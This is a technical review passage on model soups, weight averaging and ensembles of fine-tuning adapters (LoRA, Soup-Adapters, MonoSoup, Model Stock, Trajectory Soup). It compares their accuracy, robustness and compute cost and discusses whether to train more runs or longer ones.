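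Predictions give a better idea of useful diversity. Using CommonsenseQA, the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues varied either the adapters' starting values or the order of the training data. Either change alone let an output ensemble improve on its members, but data order contributed more. The gains could vanish when training kept every adapter close to the pretrained model, by penalising changes in its predictions or by stopping early. Members can therefore be too close together as well as too far apart, though low rank alone did not stop ensembles from helping.

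Low rank is a clearer limitation for MonoSoup, which rescales the strong and weak directions of a single update. A rank-8 update has at most eight directions, so it lacks the many weak directions that full fine-tuning produces. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on English mathematics with a rank-8 adapter, merged the adapter into the base weights and applied MonoSoup. They tested the resulting model on GSM8K and on translated mathematics questions. The last column shows MonoSoup's gain on a fully fine-tuned version of the same model.

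| Test | Base model (%) | LoRA (%) | LoRA with MonoSoup (%) | Gain with LoRA | Gain with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.1 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| English | 45.2 | 32.4 | 34.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| German | 28.8 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Chinese | 40.0 | 30.8 | 33.6 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Japanese | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Over the four languages, MonoSoup gained 1.8 points with LoRA and 3.1 with full fine-tuning. The difference fits the explanation based on rank, but the experiment is a poor test of it. LoRA training lowered the score on every test, including by ten points on GSM8K, which tests the kind of problem the training was meant to improve. Even with MonoSoup, the model scored well below the base model on all but the Japanese questions. The two fine-tuned models also came from different training runs, so rank was not the only difference between them.

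### Soup-Adapters on ImageNet variants

The most detailed test of averaged adapters under distribution shift uses another kind of adapter. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, placed a small two-layer network after a frozen image encoder. This adapter computes a correction to the encoder's features x:

a(x) = W₂ · σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

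where σ is a nonlinear function. Training is cheaper than with LoRA because the error signal never has to travel back through the encoder.

A Soup-Adapter averages the corrections of several adapters trained with different settings. It combines them into one wider adapter by stacking their W₁ matrices and placing their W₂ matrices, each divided by the number of adapters, side by side. Each member's hidden neurons remain separate, so the wider adapter gives exactly the averaged correction in a single pass. A Soup-Adapter is therefore an ensemble of adapters, not an average of their weights as its name suggests.

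Roschkowski tested the method with four labelled images per ImageNet class, using CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 is an image model trained without captions, so its unadapted classifier compares each new image with the average features of the labelled ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on ImageNet and then averaged over four variants (ImageNet-V2, -Sketch, -A and -R).

| Encoder | Unadapted | Average single adapter | Soup-Adapter |
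|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.5 / 49.8 | 64.7 / 48.6 | 65.9 / 49.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.5 / 74.6 | 77.5 / 73.4 | 78.7 / 74.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 72.2 / 64.6 | 73.8 / 62.8 | 74.9 / 64.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 73.7 / 71.8 | 75.8 / 70.6 | 76.6 / 71.7 |

Like full fine-tuning, a single adapter raised accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on the variants. Combining four adapters for DINOv2, or six for CLIP, recovered most or all of that loss and added another point on ImageNet. The Soup-Adapter beat the average single adapter on all five test sets for all eight encoders.

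The Soup-Adapters were usually no more robust than the unadapted model. All eight scored below it on ImageNet-R, and seven did on ImageNet-A. Comparing the ensemble with an average adapter rather than the best one also favours the ensemble, although a practitioner with so few labelled images might be unable to tell which adapter is best.

The method is also less sensitive to a poorly chosen residual ratio, which controls how strongly the correction changes the original features, much as WiSE-FT's coefficient controls how far the weights move. Across 11 datasets with two labelled images per class, single adapters lost 3.5 points when the ratio was 0.9 instead of the best value, while Soup-Adapters lost 2.0. On ImageNet, three or four adapters gave much of the improvement in robustness, and the gains levelled off by ten.

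### LoRA ensembles under distribution shift

Few studies test LoRA directly, and most of those combine the adapters' outputs rather than their weights. They show how well an ensemble of adapters performs, but not whether a merged LoRA soup would keep the benefit.

In 2023, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph fine-tuned five adapters on CommonsenseQA and tested the ensemble on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. They also trained on some MMLU subjects and tested on others. The ensemble gave more reliable probabilities on unfamiliar questions, but it did not stop the model from forgetting MMLU material as it learned CommonsenseQA.

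Lin and colleagues report results for an ensemble that needs fewer resources, combining the outputs of three checkpoints from one LoRA run. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on two other sets of science questions and four groups of MMLU subjects. The table shows average results across these six test sets, which all differ from the training data. Lower calibration error is better.

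| Method | OpenBookQA accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Shifted calibration error (%) | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 77.7 | 52.4 | 30.0 | 1 |
| Three checkpoints of one run | 78.2 | 51.8 | 25.4 | 3 |
| One adapter with temperature scaling | 77.7 | 53.0 | 14.7 | 1 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 81.6 | 53.5 | 12.4 | 2.8 |

Bayesian-LoRA learns a probability distribution over the adapter's weights in a single training run, then averages the predictions of several adapters drawn from it. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as it does for an ordinary adapter.

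The checkpoint ensemble improved calibration on the shifted questions but not accuracy. Temperature scaling improved calibration three times as much without the extra passes. The differences in accuracy are hard to distinguish from noise, since temperature scaling's reported accuracy on the engineering questions was 3.2 points above the plain adapter's, even though temperature scaling cannot change which answer a model ranks first.

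Independent adapters should make more varied errors than checkpoints of one run. In a similar test, *BLoB* (2024) compares its method, which learns a distribution over adapters, with baselines that include an ensemble. It fine-tunes models on OpenBookQA and tests them on other science questions and on college chemistry and physics. On the college questions, the method's uncertainty estimates were about as good as the ensemble's, so several separate runs brought no clear advantage there. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) lists only about 100 test questions for each of the two college subjects, so one question changes accuracy by about one percentage point and small differences mean little.

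These authors describe the benefit of LoRA ensembles for uncertainty estimates as marginal, whereas the 2023 study found consistent gains in accuracy and calibration. Training length may explain some of the disagreement. The 2023 adapters trained for 20 passes over small datasets and became very overconfident, so an ensemble had more overconfidence to correct.

Averaging weights along a single training run takes even less compute. *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to LoRA and reports that it generalises better to shifted data than ordinary LoRA training. A version that combines several runs is also among its best performers. The paper attributes the accuracy gain to weight averaging and the use of different low-loss regions, and the calibration gain to random sampling around the average.

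*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) trained 16 adapters on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The ensemble remained more accurate and better calibrated than the alternatives as corruption of the test images increased. It was also better at recognising images from outside the training classes, but on that task even one LoRA network beat an ensemble of separately trained full networks. Part of the advantage may therefore come from adapting the pretrained model with LoRA rather than from ensembling.

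The usual question sets are less informative for newer language models. In tests by Samplawski and colleagues, a Qwen3 model scored 91.2 percent on the ARC-Challenge science questions before fine-tuning and 91.8 percent afterwards, leaving little room for an ensemble to improve. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7 to 84.2 percent on a new task about logic circuits. The same circuit can appear as a diagram or a formula, so researchers can train on one form and test on the other without changing the correct answer.

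## For a given budget, is it better to train more models or one model for longer?

If a practitioner would run a sweep anyway, averaging its networks takes almost no extra compute. Training networks only to average them adds the compute of a full run for each one, and the second network improves the result far more than the tenth. In the closest test on a language model, dividing a fixed budget among three runs gained 0.17 points over averaging one long run, which is within the variation between runs. Tripling the budget gained 0.41 points.

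### The cost of a soup with and without a sweep

Li and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet takes around 4 GPU-hours, or four hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 72-run sweep took about 288 GPU-hours. For someone who needed the sweep anyway to find good settings, making the greedy soup adds only 58 minutes, about 0.3 percent of the total. But someone who would otherwise have trained one network has to train 71 more to make the same soup.

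The sweep does not have to be large. Wortsman and colleagues added the 72 networks to the pool in random order, and at almost every pool size the greedy soup beat the best single network found so far on ImageNet and on the variants. With the much larger ViT-G/14, the most robust of 58 networks averaged 84.68 percent accuracy on the variants, below the greedy soup's 85.02. Finding that network also required labelled images from the variants, which the soup did not need.

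A better averaging method can reduce the number of models that need to be trained. To reach 81 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the greedy soup needed more than 54 of the CLIP networks, which took over 200 GPU-hours to train. MEHL-Soup with separate coefficients for each layer needed fewer than 27 networks and under 100 GPU-hours. This comparison covers only ImageNet accuracy.

A sweep takes a lot of training to improve a single network. Jang and colleagues trained one good recipe twice and averaged the two networks. The average scored 80.24 percent on ImageNet and 47.76 percent on the variants, nearly the same as the best of the 72 networks in the original sweep, with less than a twentieth of the training. But they modelled their recipe on that sweep, so this comparison leaves out the training used to find it. A practitioner with a new task may not have such a recipe.

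### Costs and gains for CLIP ViT-B/32

The table below assumes that a run of ten passes over ImageNet, roughly the average length in the sweep, takes 4 GPU-hours. Each network has 87 million weights and takes up 0.35 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. The storage column gives the space needed for networks while the practitioner builds the final model. "Trained" means the final layer was first trained alone on ImageNet, which takes a little extra compute, and "captions" means it was built from CLIP's captions. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on the five variants, in percent.

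| Method | Final layer | Training (GPU-hours) | Storage (GB) | Selection | Passes per input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 72 runs | Trained | 288 | 0.7 | 72 tests, 29 minutes | 1 | 80.38 / 47.83 |
| Uniform soup of 72 | Trained | 288 | 0.7 | None | 1 | 79.97 / 51.45 |
| Greedy soup of 72 | Trained | 288 | 25 | 143 tests, 58 minutes | 1 | 81.03 / 50.75 |
| Output ensemble of 72 | Trained | 288 | 25, permanently | None | 72 | 81.19 / 50.77 |
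| Uniform soup of 48 | Captions | 192 | 0.7 | None | 1 | 79.76 / 52.08 |
| Greedy soup of 48 | Captions | 192 | 17 | Up to 95 tests, 38 minutes | 1 | 80.42 / 50.83 |
| Two runs with Model Stock | Captions | 8 | 1 | None | 1 | 79.89 / 50.99 |
| One run with a moving average | Either | 4 | 0.7 | None | 1 | – |
| One run edited with MonoSoup | Captions | 4 | 0.7 | None, 3 seconds to edit | 1 | 78.9 / 53.1 |
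| One ordinary run | Captions | 4 | 0.4 | None | 1 | 78.35 / 47.03 |

Accuracies are comparable only between rows with the same kind of final layer. Even the "captions" rows are not fully comparable, because the 48 runs used varied settings while the smaller experiments used one recipe. The moving average has no score because the gains described earlier were measured on DomainBed with a different network.

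In the "captions" rows, moving from one ordinary run to two runs merged with Model Stock took 4 more GPU-hours and added 1.5 points on ImageNet and 4.0 on the variants. Moving from there to a soup of 48 models took another 184 GPU-hours and added only about half a point on ImageNet with greedy selection, or about one point on the variants with uniform averaging.

The output ensemble uses most of its compute after training. Each validation test of Li and colleagues' greedy soup took 24 seconds for about 26,000 images, or roughly 1,000 images a second. At that speed, the ensemble's 71 extra passes per image would use another 288 GPU-hours after about 16 million images.

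The figure of 4 GPU-hours is uncertain. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues estimate 150 minutes for ten ViT-B/32 runs, or 15 minutes each. Making ten passes over ImageNet in 15 minutes would require a processor to train on about 14,000 images a second, compared with 900 a second at 4 hours. Newer hardware or shorter runs may explain part of the difference. The ratios between the rows hold either way, because they depend only on the amount of training.

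Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also say that MonoSoup is about 2,900 times faster than a soup of ten ViT-B/32 networks. That ratio compares 3.1 seconds of editing with the training of all ten networks, but it leaves out the training of the network that MonoSoup edits. Including that run reduces the speedup to about ten times, unless the network was picked from a sweep. MonoSoup does save storage, and it saves more for larger models. For Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, ten checkpoints take up 560 gigabytes and one takes up 56.

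A moving average takes so few resources that it is worth keeping for every run, including runs that will go into a soup. In the ViT-G experiment, Wortsman and colleagues kept two moving averages per run, one covering a much longer stretch of training than the other. The longer average generally gave the best single network, but the greedy soup scored higher on validation images when built from the shorter ones. The soup still beat the best moving average, so combining separate runs gave a benefit that averaging within a run did not. The best moving average also came from the 58-run sweep, so a practitioner with only one run would probably have had a lower-scoring average.

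### Several short runs or fewer long ones

In their tests of Model Stock, Jang and colleagues included several designs with the same total number of passes over ImageNet. They merged the networks during training in every design with more than one run.

| Total passes | GPU-hours | Design | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on the variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.4 | One run of 16 passes | 79.7 | 46.7 |
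| 16 | 6.4 | Two runs of 8 passes | 80.1 | 48.8 |
| 24 | 9.6 | Three runs of 8 passes | 80.2 | 48.8 |
| 32 | 12.8 | Four runs of 8 passes | 80.4 | 48.9 |
| 32 | 12.8 | Two runs of 16 passes | 81.2 | 48.7 |

With a budget of 16 passes, two runs of 8 beat one run of 16 on both measures. With 32, two runs of 16 beat four runs of 8 by 0.8 points on ImageNet and were about equal on the variants. Going from one run to two was therefore worth halving the length of each run, but going from two to four was not. The last row comes from a separate part of the study, so small differences in the training recipe may have contributed. Model Stock also moves the weights back towards the pretrained network, so these results are weaker evidence about plain averages.

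A practitioner could also use the budget to train one network with a better method. Jang and colleagues compare several such methods for the larger CLIP model ViT-B/16, on ImageNet and four variants, excluding ObjectNet. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 82.8 percent on ImageNet and 57.7 percent on the variants. FLYP, which fine-tunes with CLIP's original image-and-caption loss, scored 82.6 and 60.5 percent. LP-FT, which trains the final layer first, scored 81.7 and 60.5 percent. Model Stock scored higher than all three, at 84.1 and 62.4 percent, but it used two runs.

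### Trajectory Soup

Huang and colleagues at Ant Group and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published the largest test of this trade-off in September 2026. It concerns mid-training, a late stage in which developers continue training a pretrained language model on selected high-quality text. Their model, Ling-3.0-Tiny, has 7.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It had already trained on 30 trillion tokens.

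In this model, longer mid-training soon stopped helping. Benchmark scores rose quickly, levelled off and eventually fell. The researchers therefore tried spending the tokens on several runs, in a method called Trajectory Soup:

1. Start N branches from the same checkpoint, each with a slightly different training recipe.
2. Train every branch for the same number of tokens and save a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens.
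3. Rank the checkpoints within each branch by validation score and average the best K.
4. Average the results from all the branches equally.

The final model is the equally weighted average of all N × K selected checkpoints. The first branch used the standard recipe, the second used a different data order, and the third used a lower learning rate and half the batch size. Later tests added a fourth branch, whose learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak, and a fifth with different optimiser momentum.

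The main comparison used the first three branches and two token budgets. In the equal-token test, the branches split the tokens of one long run, so a total of 600 billion would give each branch 200 billion. In the expanded test, each branch could train on the full 600 billion. The plain soup averaged only the last checkpoint of each branch. To see whether the gains lasted, Huang and colleagues also gave each model the same instruction fine-tuning and evaluated it on different tests.

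| Model | Token budget | Average score (%) | Score after further fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average of 12 checkpoints from one run | 1 | 68.55 | 61.11 |
| Plain soup of three branches | 1 | 68.43 | 61.05 |
| Trajectory Soup, three branches | 1 | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Plain soup of three branches | 3 | 68.67 | 61.23 |
| Trajectory Soup, three branches | 3 | 68.96 | 61.52 |

With equal tokens, averaging the endpoints of several shorter runs scored slightly below averaging checkpoints from one long run, while Trajectory Soup scored 0.17 points above the long-run average. The pattern was the same for a smaller model with 2 billion parameters and two branches. For that model, the best single-run average scored 49.55 percent, while Trajectory Soup scored 49.64 percent with equal tokens and 50.07 percent with the larger budget. Trajectory Soup's coding score fell slightly at both budgets.

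Each further branch helped less than the one before:

| Branches, up to 600 billion tokens each | Best score (%) | Gain from the last branch added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.55 | – |
| 2 | 68.79 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 68.96 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 69.03 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 69.08 | 0.05 |

The fifth branch used as many tokens as the first and gained 0.05 points.

The choice of checkpoints mattered more than the number of branches. With three full-length branches, averaging the best four checkpoints from each scored 68.96 percent, while averaging the last four from each scored 68.35, below the best single-run average. Using every checkpoint scored 68.60. The best soups contained about 10 to 16 checkpoints in total, and with too many checkpoints, a soup of four branches scored lower than the best soup of two. Weighting checkpoints unequally did not help, nor did taking more from one branch than from another.

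### What averaging one run cannot remove

Huang and colleagues explain the results by dividing the variation between checkpoints into two parts. Within a run, the weights fluctuate around a central position. The centre itself is also displaced by an amount that the run picks up by chance and then carries through all its later checkpoints. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss,

expected excess loss = B + V_within / (N · K_eff) + V_between / N

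where B is the loss from being off-centre on average, V_within comes from the fluctuations and V_between from the lasting displacement. K_eff is the effective number of checkpoints per branch. If every pair of checkpoints in a branch has correlation r, then K_eff = K/[1 + (K − 1)r]. With r = 1/3, four checkpoints count as two, and no number of checkpoints counts as more than three.

More checkpoints per run shrink only the V_within term, while more runs shrink both V_within and V_between. But on a fixed budget, more runs means each run is shorter, and B is larger when training stops early. In an invented example, V_within = 0.24, V_between = 0.12, r = 1/3, and B is 0.10 for full-length runs and 0.24 for runs a third as long.

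| Model | B | Within runs | Between runs | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint of a full run | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Four checkpoints of a full run | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| One checkpoint from each of three short runs | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Four checkpoints from each of three short runs | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Four checkpoints from each of three full runs | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

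The three middle rows use budgets no larger than the last row's, and their order matches the equal-token results. Splitting a budget across several models helps only if the reduction in variance outweighs the harm from shorter training. This is most likely once a single run has levelled off, because the end of that run adds little.

Including weaker checkpoints can also raise B, which explains why the best soups leave some checkpoints out. With more branches, V_within is already small, so the best number of checkpoints per branch should be lower.

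The formula also predicts diminishing returns. Averaging N branches removes a share 1 − 1/N of V_between, which is 50 percent for two branches and 80 percent for five. If benchmark scores followed the same rule, the 0.53 points gained from five branches would be 80 percent of the possible gain, and further branches, however many, would add at most about 0.13 points. This estimate is rough because the theory concerns validation loss rather than benchmark scores and assumes that the branches vary independently.

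### Are the gains larger than the noise?

Huang and colleagues report one result for each design and did not repeat the whole experiment. The best available measure of noise is the spread among the three branches when each is averaged separately. The branches scored 68.55, 68.46 and 68.34 percent, a range of 0.21 points. With equal tokens, Trajectory Soup beat the best branch by 0.17 points, which is less than that range. With the larger budget, its gain was 0.41 points, about twice the range and harder to attribute to chance.

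After further fine-tuning, the three single-run averages scored 60.67, 61.11 and 60.67 percent, a range of 0.44 points. Trajectory Soup's gains over the best single-run average, 0.28 and 0.41 points, are both smaller than that range. The branch that scored highest before fine-tuning tied for lowest afterwards, so differences of a tenth of a point between base models seem to mean little.

The selection procedure may inflate the scores. The tables rank checkpoints by validation accuracy, although the described method uses validation loss. Huang and colleagues also used the same validation signal to choose how many branches and checkpoints to report, and they acknowledge that the reported scores are therefore not fully independent of selection. Their test with equal numbers of candidate checkpoints reduces this concern, but the two-branch average in that test had twice as many training tokens.

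The chart of scores against compute shows a wider gap, partly because it compares Trajectory Soup with unaveraged checkpoints. The curve fitted to those checkpoints reaches 66.9 percent at 600 billion tokens. Averaging within one run raised the score to 68.55 percent, and using three full-length branches raised it to 68.96 percent, so about four fifths of the gain came from averaging within a run.

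Counting tokens also leaves out the storage needed for checkpoints and the compute needed to test them and search for the best combination. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint is about 16 gigabytes, and three full-length branches produce 72 checkpoints. But a developer with enough processors can train the branches at the same time and finish sooner than with one long run.

The average score covers 41 general benchmark configurations in knowledge, reading, mathematics and coding, none of which measures robustness to a chosen distribution shift. If averaging separate runs helps more under distribution shift, as it did for CLIP, these benchmarks could understate its value.

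### An example with four runs

Suppose a reader has 16 GPU-hours, enough for four ten-pass runs of CLIP ViT-B/32, and has labelled validation images similar to the training data but none from the shifted data. The table shows results on ImageNet and its variants for plans within that budget.

| Plan | GPU-hours | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on the variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ten-pass run, edited with MonoSoup | 4 | 78.9 | 53.1 |
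| Two ten-pass runs, averaged and then edited with MonoSoup | 8 | 79.0 | 53.8 |
| Two ten-pass runs, Model Stock | 8 | 79.9 | 51.0 |
| Four 8-pass runs, Model Stock | 12.8 | 80.4 | 48.9 |
| Two 16-pass runs, Model Stock | 12.8 | 81.2 | 48.7 |

The choice depends on whether the reader already has a recipe that works. If so, two runs are enough. For performance on familiar data, the better option is two long runs combined with Model Stock. For robustness, it is two short runs, averaged and then moved back towards the pretrained weights, provided the pretrained network can already do the task. More runs of the same recipe are a poor use of the remaining hours. In Jang and colleagues' plain averages, going from two runs to five added only 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.8 on the variants.

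Without a trusted recipe, it is better to train all four networks, with different but moderate learning rates and image distortions and the same starting final layer. Validation images may not be enough to identify which learning rate harms robustness, so averaging the four is safer than relying on one. In the nearest published result, Wortsman and colleagues averaged three networks that differed only in their distortions, and the average beat the best of the three by about one point on ImageNet and more than four points on the variants.

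A good first step is to test the equal average of all four networks. If it scores clearly below the best single network on the validation images, at least one member probably does not average well with the others. Greedy selection can leave that member out, and takes about three minutes for four networks at the speed Li and colleagues measured.
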